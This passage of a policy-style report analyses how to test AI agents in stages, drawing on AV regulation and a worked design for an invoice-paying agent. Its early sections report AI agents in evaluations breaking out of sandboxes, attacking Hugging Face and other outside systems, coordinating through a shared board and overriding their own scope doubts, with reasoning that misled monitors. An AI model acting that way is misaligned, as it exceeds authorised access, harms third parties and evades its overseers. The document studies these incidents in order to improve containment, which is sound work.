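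One check at the start is not enough, because test systems change. Suppose each week's changes have a 1% chance of opening a path to the internet. The chance that at least one path opens within a year is

1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%.

A weekly check would find a gap within a week, but it wouldn't lower this figure. OpenAI warns that gaps often come from human error or from several changes that seem unrelated to security. It is building tools that use its own models to attack its boundaries regularly.

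Checking would have helped OpenAI less in July, because it had already tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws that no one had discovered. A program that tries known escape routes shows only that those routes are closed. When agents may be better at finding flaws than the people who built the environment, testers need several barriers that can't all be breached through the same flaw.

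### Telling the agent what is in scope

None of Anthropic's instructions in the four incidents listed the systems that the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic also falsely told the models that there was no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat anything they found as part of the test. Testers could instead list the permitted targets and tell the agent to stop and report if it reaches anything else. This instruction remains correct even if the testers have misconfigured the machine.

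Clear limits made a large difference when Anthropic reran Opus 4.7's incident, but their effect can fade. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next action, and in 40% when the model had taken three more turns since reading it. Each run in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a limit stated at the start may have little influence by the end.

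The agents at OpenAI also show why instructions can't replace a barrier. One wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then set its doubts aside because of the goal. It's worth telling the invoice agent to contact only the mock suppliers, but the mail server should still block mail to anyone else.

### Impossible tasks

ExploitGym, the hacking test behind OpenAI's July incident, has 898 tasks. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of them (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

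The first sign had come two months earlier, in training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't open. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to get online through the package service.

Anthropic's fourth incident fits the same pattern. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, found that it couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. If it had been able to exit, the run might have ended without harm.

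A test of a model's limits has to include tasks that earlier models failed, so testers shouldn't delete every unsolved task. It is better to let the agent report that a task seems broken or impossible within the rules, and to record this as a separate result. If reporting is easy, a model may give up on a task it could have solved, and the testers will then underestimate it. They could reduce this problem by giving full credit for such a report only on a few tasks they know to be impossible, without telling the agent which ones. OpenAI is now training its models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task can't be done.

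The mock company needs the same provision. If a test invoice refers to an order that the developers forgot to create, the agent should be able to hand the invoice to a person. Otherwise the agent may search other people's mailboxes for the order or invent one.

### Watching the runs

Testers took anywhere from a few days to seven months to notice that their agents were attacking outsiders:

| Test | When agents acted against outsiders | When the testers found out |
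|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August |
| Anthropic, the other three incidents | From April | 24 July |
| Google | May | Late July, when Irregular notified the developers |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | From 8 July | 19 to 20 July |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July |

There was time to intervene in some of these cases. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published its malicious software at about its 1,400th. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

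An alert is useful only if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged the same kind of activity. Staff on call traced it to the hacking test and decided not to stop the run. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected anything that led it to the cause.

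OpenAI now requires staff to pause the activity when the most severe alerts arrive, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This will interrupt some legitimate tests. If a monitor wrongly flags one run in 1,000 and a developer does 10,000 runs a day, staff will get ten daily false alarms and may become less careful about dismissing alarms.

Outgoing data gives a monitor evidence that is hard to dismiss, whereas a model's written reasoning can mislead it, as Mythos 5's did. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026), began investigating within an hour. For the invoice agent, an alert on any message addressed outside the mock company would be easy to set up and would not depend on the agent's account of what it was doing.

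### Keeping runs apart

OpenAI meant most of its agents to work alone, but many of them shared the package service and used the same login for it. According to Willison's summary of findings by METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that investigated the incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

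Once the agents were in contact, any agent's discovery was available to all of them. They also influenced each other for the worse. One agent paused because it recognised it had no permission to attack Hugging Face. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused to take part, but that didn't stop the rest.

Sharing also distorts the measurement, because a result meant to measure what one agent can do in one run could include the work of hundreds of agents. If several copies of the invoice agent use one mock ledger, a copy that leaves a note in a supplier's record may change what the next copy does, and the developers will wrongly count the two runs as independent.

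Agents on separate machines can still pass information to each other through a shared service that stores what they write. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, which erased the board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to leave each other notes. It would be safer to give each run its own copy of every service it can write to, and to delete the copies afterwards. This takes more computing, but it removes whatever one agent leaves behind for the next.

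### Outside evaluators

Developers use outside evaluators partly because an independent company may design tests that the developers wouldn't think of. But at least four developers used Irregular, so its mistakes led to incidents at all of them. In a statement quoted by Semafor, Irregular said this wasn't a "sandbox escape". That is accurate for Irregular's own tests, but it doesn't reduce the company's share of the responsibility, since those tests had no barrier for the agents to break through.

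The developers share the blame. A source told Sabin's publication that they and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. A written agreement should therefore name who checks the connection before each exercise and who can stop the exercise. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they run its unreleased models without the usual protections against hacking.

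Strict containment requirements could drive out small evaluators and leave developers to evaluate their own agents. Developers could prevent this by providing the sealed environment and letting evaluators bring the exercises. Evaluators would then have to trust the developer's logs, so they should keep their own copies.

### The Australian guidance

ASD's *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-security and signals intelligence agency, published on 12 November 2026, is about this kind of high-risk testing. It lists four key actions:

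- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access
- limit permissions, and use short-lived credentials that staff can quickly revoke
- practise emergency shutdowns
- fix weaknesses, and apply the lessons of past incidents to later tests.

ASD also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The OpenAI incident supports this warning, because the agents reasoned their way past their doubts. It also supports ASD's advice on shutdowns. After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI did not report until 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models involved, and it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

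Short-lived credentials would have helped less. OpenAI's agents started their message board with a login the company had given them, so revoking it sooner could have slowed them down. But they later used software flaws to get administrator access, which let them create new logins.

None of the four key actions deals specifically with impossible tasks or contact between runs. Both are part of the exercise's design, which a security team may never see. A team could limit every permission and rehearse every shutdown, and still give its agents 198 tasks that no model has solved. ASD had given broader advice on outside suppliers and isolation in July, when it told organisations adopting AI agents to check third-party tools before using them, isolate agents, monitor them continuously, and increase their autonomy only as confidence grows (ASD, 2026).

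### Who answers for the damage

A firm in a regulatory sandbox knows its obligations before it starts. In the EU it remains liable for damage it causes to other people, and in some of the British trials it had to promise refunds. The organisations that agents attacked in 2026 hadn't agreed to take part, and some didn't know about the attacks until a developer told them.

European officials and lawyers disagree about how far the EU's AI Act covers such cases, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The European Commission says developers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. Since August, the Commission's AI Office has been able to ask a developer to restrict a model's availability on the EU market, or to withdraw or recall the model. Brando Benifei,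 who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks these powers are sufficient but the Office needs more staff, expertise and political support.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, is less sure. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around placing something on the market or putting it into service, so applying its powers to an unreleased model raises difficult questions. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face.

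Both sides could be partly right, because a duty to reduce risk may apply throughout training, while an order to withdraw a model from sale achieves nothing if nobody is selling it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds that a developer can say it has shut down one model and then use another. He suggests that regulators consider measures such as restricting internet access until the developer has dealt with the safety problem. Such restrictions would suit these incidents much better than a recall.

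The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when the company's models left a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The Commission therefore seems to believe that the duty to report covers at least some accidents during testing.

On compensation, Gori notes that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether it is enough for an AI developer to say that it didn't want the accident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. If regulators did examine this, records of boundary checks, alerts and decisions to continue a run would be important evidence. OpenAI's decision on 27 June would then be hard to defend. A developer would have a much better case if it had checked its boundary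 every day and stopped at the first alarm.

Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena about the Hugging Face incident in August, and officials in other states asked it to preserve documents. So far, outside technical investigators have depended on the companies' cooperation. METR and Redwood's researchers spent six days at OpenAI, and Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for an initial eight weeks.

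A developer that provides the model and an evaluator that provides the faulty environment can agree by contract which of them will pay for any harm. Such a contract normally binds only its signatories. If a test of the invoice agent emails a false notice to a real supplier, the supplier can still bring its own claim, and it may sue the finance director's firm because that firm's name was on the email.

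## Graduation criteria: what should count as passing a stage

Even when everyone agrees who would pay for an accident during testing, somebody has to decide when the testing is finished. A graduation criterion is the rule that says what evidence moves a system to the next stage. For the invoice agent, the next stage after the mock company might be real invoices, with a person approving every payment. Most schemes use one of four kinds of criterion, or a mixture:

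- *Time or distance served.* The agent has worked for three months, or the car has driven 50,000 miles.
- *A checklist.* The system has coped with every situation on a list.
- *A failure rate.* The system has done enough tasks to show, with stated confidence, that it fails less often than some limit.
- *A safety case.* The developer has written an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use, and a reviewer has accepted it.

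### California's required miles

California requires companies to test driverless vehicles over a set distance and to submit a safety case. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to run a commercial service. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) reports that each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. Low-speed vehicles need 10,000 miles, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

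A car therefore needs 100,000 miles in total before it can carry the public without a driver. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, American drivers have a reported crash about once every 526,000 miles. A car as safe as those drivers would have an 83% chance of finishing the 100,000 miles without a crash, and a car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 15% chance. Even a crash-free record would rule out only crash rates more than about 16 times the human rate. The mileage rule requires the company to drive the miles and give the DMV an assessment of the data, but it doesn't require a crash-free record.

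Sidley points out that California will be the only state to require a set number of test miles, although research shows that proving safety would take hundreds of millions of miles. The requirement makes more sense as a way to catch frequent faults. A fault that occurs once every 20,000 miles on average has a 92% chance of appearing within 50,000 miles.

How much a company learns also depends on where and when it drives the miles. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet would drive 100,000 miles in a little over four hours, and it might not rain in that time. The rules reduce this problem by requiring miles throughout the car's "operational design domain", the roads and conditions in which its maker intends it to drive.

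### Why California dropped disengagement reports

Until this year, companies testing in California also had to report disengagements. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the automation because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. Miles per disengagement could easily be mistaken for a safety score. In his 2023 slides, Liu compared one accident per million miles for human drivers with one disengagement per 10,000 miles for automated vehicles, as a sign of a major safety gap.

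These quantities aren't comparable, because most disengagements don't prevent a crash. If 1 in 200 does, a car that disengages every 10,000 miles would crash once in two million miles without its safety driver, half as often as the human drivers on Liu's slide. If 1 in 50 does, it would crash twice as often as them. Nobody can tell from the reports what the real fraction is. A company can also improve its score by testing on easy roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes the testing more dangerous.

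The California DMV dropped the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The DMV describes them there as covering every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. The legal definition was narrower, so companies may have been counting different things.

Companies now report a takeover only if the driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the system from driving reliably. They also report hard braking and cars that get stuck in traffic. The new count leaves out harmless takeovers but may also leave out some dangerous ones. If a car drives towards a closed lane without detecting a problem and the driver steps in, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned.

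A trial of the invoice agent could produce a similarly misleading number. If a bookkeeper approves 99% of the payments the agent proposes, the agent may be very good, or the bookkeeper may have stopped reading them. The finance director could find out which by slipping some wrong payments into the queue and counting how many the bookkeeper stops.

### A driving licence for software

Liu calls Mcity's staged scenarios a driver licensing test and distinguishes them from the "driving intelligence test" in continuous simulated traffic. The licensing test is a checklist with a minimum standard for each situation.

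An examiner can license a human after a short drive because people generalise, so someone who can merge at one roundabout can usually merge at the next. The same inference is unsafe for software, as shown by Autoware, the driving software that got stuck when another car merged at one particular position. Repeating each situation with varied speeds and gaps helps, but if a car handles 30 different cut-ins without a failure, an examiner can conclude only that it fails in fewer than about 10% of such situations. A checklist is therefore much more useful for failing a car than for passing one. Autoware failed 8 of Mcity's 14 competencies, which was enough to show that it wasn't ready, even without knowing its crash rate.

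*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) reports that no widely accepted standard exists for how much testing an agent needs, so each project chooses its own test cases and acceptable failure rate. It cites a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests examined things like security, privacy and performance. If a developer wrote 400 tests for the invoice agent in the same proportion, only about 30 would be divided among all of those subjects, and passing all 400 would show very little about how the agent handles fraud.

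Huo and colleagues suggest measuring coverage by what an agent does, such as which tools it uses and what it has in memory when it uses them. The invoice agent's list might then include paying a bill after the bank has timed out, with a half-finished payment already in the ledger.

### A gate that almost everyone passes

Britain's FCA reported that about 90% of the firms that completed a test in its first round were moving towards a wider launch. CMS Law-Now, a legal news service, reports that most firms with restricted authorisation later got full authorisation, and that 40% of participants secured funding during or after their tests.

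A little probability limits what a 90% pass rate can mean. Let g be the share of candidates that are safe and r the share that pass. Even if the gate never stops a safe candidate, the share of safe ones among those that pass is at most

g / r.

If 80% of candidates are safe and 90% pass the gate, at most 0.8/0.9, or 89%, of those that pass are safe. If the gate passes candidates at random, the share stays at 80%. When this many candidates pass, a customer learns little from a pass beyond what she could have guessed from the candidates' general quality.

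The FCA's 90% isn't really a pass rate, because the firms themselves decided whether to go on to a launch, while the FCA decided who got full authorisation. Most of the selection had happened earlier, when the FCA accepted 24 of 69 applicants. A high pass rate at the end can be healthy if weak candidates have already dropped out or fixed their faults.

Testers can check whether a gate works by sending through candidates they know to be bad. Software engineers check their tests this way when they deliberately break a program in many small ways and count how many of the broken versions the tests catch. The invoice agent's testers could build 20 faulty versions, including one that misses duplicate invoices and one that accepts any email about a change of bank. If the gate stops 19 of them, a pass is useful evidence that a candidate is sound, even if nearly every real candidate passes, but if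 the gate stops only six, a pass is weak evidence.

### Choosing a pass mark, and counting the retries

Suppose the finance director wants the agent to have fewer than 1 serious failure in 10,000 tasks, and wants 95% confidence. If the test has n tasks and allows up to c failures, an agent with failure rate p passes with probability of roughly

Σ e^(−np) (np)^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to c.

She sets p to 1 in 10,000, sets this probability to 5%, and solves for n. With no failures allowed, this is the rule of three again. The table gives the number of tasks and shows how often a better agent would pass:

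| Serious failures allowed | Tasks needed | Agent exactly at the limit passes | Agent with half that failure rate passes | Agent with a tenth of it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 5% | 46% | 99% |

All three tests are equally strict with an agent at the limit. The longer ones are fairer to good agents because they allow a few failures, so a good agent can still pass after an unlucky one. A developer confident in its agent should therefore prefer a longer test, if it can run one.

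The 5% applies to a single attempt. If an agent exactly at the limit may try ten times, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Retries mostly help borderline agents. An agent that fails at twice the allowed rate has only about a 2.5% chance of passing the clean test in ten attempts. To bring the borderline agent's chance of passing at least once in ten attempts back down to 5%, each attempt would need about 53,000 clean tasks instead of 30,000. That is a moderate increase, but testers can set it correctly only if they know how many attempts there will be. A developer can hide retries by running the test privately first, or by entering ten slightly different versions and submitting the one that passed. The simplest protection is to register each attempt before it starts.

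An agent that has failed and been repaired should get another attempt, with fresh tasks so that it can't pass by having learned the old ones. Without a repair, a pass on the second attempt may just be luck. Huo and colleagues note that an agent may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next even though nothing has changed, which makes it easy for developers to dismiss a failure as a fluke.

The rules that the California DMV adopted also allow a kind of retry, because the department must tell a company what is deficient in its application and give it reasonable time to correct it. This makes sense for documents, since supplying a missing explanation improves the application, but rerunning a test with random results until the agent passes doesn't improve the agent.

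### Safety cases and the weakest link

California's safety case must cover at least 14 areas, including cybersecurity and crash response, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by another law firm, Covington. The DMV reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts. Before it permits a commercial service, the DMV must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", which the rules don't define.

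A safety case can combine evidence that no single number could summarize, such as crash rates, brake tests and the training of remote staff. But reviewers can miss a gap in a well-written argument. The DMV asks companies to describe how their evidence supports the argument but doesn't require all the evidence, which may be highly technical and very long. A reviewer can check the reasoning from that description, but would have to ask for more evidence to learn whether the underlying tests were sound.

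Singh and colleagues propose a rule that makes gaps harder to hide. A reviewer lists every kind of evidence that a deployment claim D can't do without, a set they call Rel(D), and grades each one e(d) as absent, weak, moderate or strong. Unclear evidence counts as absent. The grade of the claim can then be no higher than

L(D) = min e(d), over all d in Rel(D).

Suppose the claim is that the invoice agent can safely pay suppliers unsupervised. The evidence that it matches invoices correctly is strong and the evidence that it resists fraud is moderate, but nobody has tested the bank's spending limit, so the claim as a whole is rated "absent". A successful test of the limit would raise the rating to "moderate", and fraud resistance would be the next thing to work on.

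One objection to this rule is that it would block almost everything. Singh and colleagues apply it to four deployment claims, about a car, a detector of attacks on a water plant, a software agent and a robot arm. They rate the evidence as weak for three and absent for one. None of the types of test environment they compare has strong evidence that its results carry over to the real world. If regulators required strong evidence throughout, they might never approve anything, including systems much safer than what people use now.

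However, the rule doesn't set the grade a release needs. A firm could reasonably accept "moderate" for a month's trial with a £500 spending limit and require a higher grade before raising the limit. Singh and colleagues also recommend narrowing the claim. "The agent handles this firm's recorded invoices correctly" may be graded "strong" even when "the agent is safe" is graded "absent".

Another option is to change the system. If the bank blocks every payment to an account that isn't on an approved list, the claim that the agent can't pay a stranger depends on the block rather than on the agent's ability to spot a fraudster. The firm then needs evidence that the block works. If the agent can edit the approved list, the claim depends on the agent's ability to spot a fraudster again.

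The rule is too lenient in one respect. If a claim needs five independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five hold is only 59%, well below the probability of the weakest premise. Singh and colleagues accept that strong grades on every item wouldn't prove the claim. The result also depends on who writes the list. They forbid reviewers to drop an item because its grade is inconvenient, but a developer can still avoid grading an item such as "resists fraud" by never listing it.

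### What should send a system back

A system that has passed a stage may also have to return to an earlier one. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Later that month the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise could still test with safety drivers, so it had in effect gone back to the first stage. It soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

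Cruise's cars had by then driven several million miles without a driver, many times what California now requires, but one still failed to recognise that a person was trapped underneath it. The DMV's complaint about misrepresentation matters just as much, because a regulator that relies on a company's own account of its evidence has little else to judge by if it can't trust that account.

The DMV's action against Waymo in November 2026 was narrower. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways after recent incidents there and banned them from those roads only. The new rules let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it drives in. A regulator that can take away one permission will probably act sooner than one that has to shut down a whole service.

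Systems can also need retesting when nothing has gone wrong. Covington lists seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days of operation, that require a company to modify its California permit. A modification requires more miles and more safety-case work. A car company needs at least 25,000 autonomous miles to change the operating parameters of a driverless testing permit.

An equivalent rule for the invoice agent would have to say which evidence each change undermines:

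| What happened | Evidence now in doubt | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The developer installs a new model | Almost everything about the agent's decisions, but not the tests of the bank's limit | Repeat the failure-rate test before the new model pays anyone unsupervised |
| The agent gets a new tool, such as the power to edit supplier records | What the agent can damage, alone or by combining tools | Return to the mock company with the new tool |
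| A new class of user arrives, such as firms with foreign suppliers | Whether the test invoices resembled the real ones | Run a supervised trial with those firms |
| The agent sends money to a fraudster | Whatever premise the fraud has shown to be false | Cut the agent's authority at once, then go back to the stage that should have caught it |

Developers replace models often, but they may not have to check all 30,000 tasks by hand each time. If the old and new models make the same decision on 29,700 tasks whose correct answers people have already confirmed, people only need to check the other 300. This works for a replayed batch of invoices, but not for long tasks in which an early difference changes everything that follows.

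An agent can also change while its model stays the same, because it accumulates memories as it works. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) warns that an agent may no longer behave as it did when it was approved. A firm therefore needs to recheck the agent regularly, as well as whenever a listed trigger occurs.

### Current practice for AI

The "validated deployment" principle in the Singapore Consensus, to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, says that the criteria for releasing an agent should depend on how much it does unsupervised, how sensitive its work is and how capable it is. The principle also calls for criteria for updating and withdrawing agents. Bengio and colleagues treat approval as something to keep reassessing. One of their examples is an Amazon Web Services scheme in which agents start with mandatory human oversight and automatically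 lose autonomy when the system detects a security problem. The principle sets no pass mark, so two firms could both follow it and release very different agents.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* shows how hard it is to judge a safety argument from outside. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

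A reviewer can accept a safety case's conclusion while rejecting much of its argument, and the reasons they accept matter a great deal for the next decision. If a model is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, its approval should expire when developers release a more capable model, which they do every few months. If it were safe because of well-tested safeguards, more of the argument might carry over to the next model. A safety case should therefore state which premise its conclusion depends on most and what would make that premise false.

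Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed stricter gates in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

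The waiting period requires only that time pass, so its value depends on what people do during it. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had attacked outside systems in January. A 90-day wait would have ended long before then, and the model's record would have looked clean. Outside evaluators would have a much better chance of finding such a problem if they spent the 90 days reading transcripts and trying to break the safeguards. A law that requires a waiting period should also specify the work to be done during it.

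### Cost, delay and who decides

Critics of strict gates have a strong case on cost. If each trial of the invoice agent costs 10 cents, 30,000 trials without a failure cost $3,000. The agent that published an iPhone app used $25 of computing to write and submit it. At that rate, 30,000 such tasks would cost $750,000, or about $30 million including the cost of waiting for Apple's reply. A large developer might pay that for an important release, but a small one couldn't.

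Delay also hurts people when the new system is safer than the old. By Waymo's count, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, or about 3 fewer per million miles. If a regulator delayed an equally safe service that would have replaced ten million miles of human driving a month, each month of delay would mean about 31 more injury crashes. But Waymo could measure this benefit only after release, and a regulator doesn't know whether an untested service is as safe as Waymo's or much more dangerous.

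Requirements for passing a stage can also protect established companies. A truck developer in California must log a million miles, 200,000 of them in the state, before starting driverless commercial service. With five trucks driving 500 miles a day each, that takes 400 days. Companies that have already been driving in Texas start well ahead, since miles from elsewhere can count. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in December. Amodei's company would certainly find outside testing easier to afford than a start-up would. This advantage is a reason to make requirements depend on what a system can do, and perhaps to subsidise testing for small developers, though it doesn't show that the tests are unnecessary.

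Others think California's requirements are too easy to meet. In August 2026, the Teamsters union sued the state over its truck rules (CBS News, *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*). Days later, Aurora and Kodiak received the first testing permits (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

In California, several parties decide whether and where self-driving cars can operate. A car's maker first tests it in controlled conditions and judges whether it is safe enough for public roads. The DMV then decides on each permit, and a separate commission regulates robotaxi services. Local emergency officials can order cars out of an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. At present, the state must also find the maker's safety case sufficient. Under the SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress, a state could no longer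 keep out a driving system whose maker had developed a safety case, as Sidley describes it.

Bengio and colleagues divide the work for AI agents similarly. Developers build the tests, the organisations that use an agent set the criteria and decide how much autonomy to allow, and third parties verify the results. The finance director therefore decides how much of her own firm's money to risk, which seems right because she will answer for the losses. But her suppliers also bear some of the risk, and nobody in this arrangement represents them. Neither she nor the developer has much reason to set a low limit on how many wrongly cancelled orders a supplier should have to accept, and choosing that limit isn't a technical question. A public authority or a trade body could set a limit for harm to outsiders and leave each firm to decide how much of its own money to risk.

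Whoever sets the limit should do so before the test begins. Once a developer has seen two serious failures in 47,400 tasks, it will find reasons, some of them good, not to count one of them.

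## A worked design: staged testing of an agent that buys and pays for small firms

Suppose the limit on harm is settled and a developer now has to plan the tests. The programme below is an illustrative design that nobody has run, and its caps, counts and prices are round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The agent being tested is a version of the invoice agent that can buy as well as pay. It reorders supplies when stock runs low, matches each invoice to an order and sends the payment. The developer wants to sell it to small firms with a part-time bookkeeper, such as cafés, workshops and dental practices.

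A transaction here is one order or one payment, and a typical firm has 100 a month. A serious failure is one in which the agent sends money to someone who isn't owed it, buys something the firm doesn't want and can't return, or deceives someone outside the firm. An attempt still counts if a cap or a person blocks it, because it shows what the agent would have done.

The programme has six stages, plus a market test in which agents with different owners deal with one another.

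| Stage | Question | What is real and what is simulated | Who takes part | Largest possible loss | Evidence needed to move on | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mock firm | Can it do the job and resist known attacks? | Real accounting software; simulated suppliers, bank and money | The developer's testers and 20 hired attackers | Computing costs, if the boundary holds | No serious failure in 3,000 varied tasks and 1,000 attacks | Any serious failure, or any contact outside the boundary |
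| 2. Replay | Can it handle real paperwork? | Real past records; simulated tools | 600 firms that lend 50 transactions each | A leak of the records | No serious failure in 30,000 transactions | Any serious failure |
| 3. Shadow mode | Can it handle today's work? | Live inputs; its proposals have no effect | 100 paid firms, for two months | A leak of live data | At most 2 serious failures in 20,000 transactions | A third serious failure |
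| 4. Approved payments | What happens when its actions have effects? | Everything is real; a person approves each transaction | The same 100 firms, for three months | £2,000 a firm each week (£200,000 in all) | At most 3 serious failures in 30,000 transactions, counting those that approvers probably missed | A fourth serious failure |
| Market test | What happens when many agents interact? | Real AI models; simulated goods and money | 1,000 buying agents and 200 selling agents | Computing costs | Brakes contain 20 staged shocks; prices stay close to independent quotes | A surge of orders that the brakes miss |
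| 5. Capped payments | Is it safe alone with small sums? | Everything is real | 400 firms drawn by lot from 1,200 applicants, for 13 weeks | £500 a firm each week (£200,000 in all) | At most 1 serious failure in 52,000 transactions | A second serious failure |
| 6. Open release | Does it stay safe as conditions change? | Everything is real | Any firm, with 5,000 at first | £5,000 a firm each week (£25 million in all) | A monthly review before any rise in caps or customer numbers | The same failure in several firms, or a new model or tool |

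The limit on a single transaction is £500 with approval, £50 in the capped stage and up to £1,000 after release. Even in the last two stages, a person approves the first payment to any new bank account. If one transaction in 500 involves a new account, a typical firm has to approve such a payment about once every five months.

### What the counts can support

Replay can support a fairly strong claim about ordinary paperwork. By the rule of three, 30,000 transactions without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000 if they were independent. But transactions from one firm tend to be awkward in the same way, so the correction for repeated runs applies to firms too. If the correlation between results within a firm is 0.01, 50 transactions from each of 600 firms are equivalent to about 20,000 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 1 in 6,700. Taking 500 from each of 60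 firms would be equivalent to only about 5,000, for a limit of 1 in 1,700. Finding 600 willing firms is more work than finding 60, but it is probably the best use of the recruiting budget.

The 1,000 attacks may be variations on only 50 tricks. Even if those 50 were a random sample of all tricks, seeing no attack succeed would rule out only a success rate above about 6% for new tricks.

In the capped stage, one serious failure in 52,000 transactions would put the rate below about 1 in 11,000, assuming transactions are independent. At that rate, a typical firm would have one serious failure every nine years, but a developer with 5,000 customers could have 45 a month. The estimate covers only transactions up to £50. A £900 bill may come from a different kind of supplier and need different judgement, so the developer should raise the cap in steps after release, perhaps to £200 and then £1,000,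 with a review before each.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent reads a firm's live email, stock records and ledger, and writes down what it would order or pay. The bookkeeper does the work as usual. She doesn't see the agent's proposals until she has finished, so she can't copy them.

If the two disagree on 3% of 20,000 transactions, reviewers have 600 cases to settle, and in some of them the bookkeeper will be wrong. They should also check a random sample of the cases where the two agree, because both may have accepted the same overcharge. If a sample of 1,000 contains no mistakes, the rate of shared mistakes is probably below 0.3%.

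*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode "the most important discipline". It lists problems that shadow mode can reveal, including missing data, fragile connections between programs and corrections that employees make without telling anyone. Those corrections matter a lot when an agent handles payments. A bookkeeper may know that one supplier always bills for a delivery twice, and fix it every month without writing it down. In shadow mode, the agent would choose to pay both bills, and the developer would discover the unwritten rule by comparing that choice with the bookkeeper's.

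The weakness of shadow mode is that the firm's records reflect the bookkeeper's decisions, not the agent's. If the agent proposes an order for napkins on Monday, the order isn't placed and no napkins arrive, so proposing them again on Tuesday is reasonable. Testers can give the agent updated stock figures each morning, but then they never see its mistakes build up.

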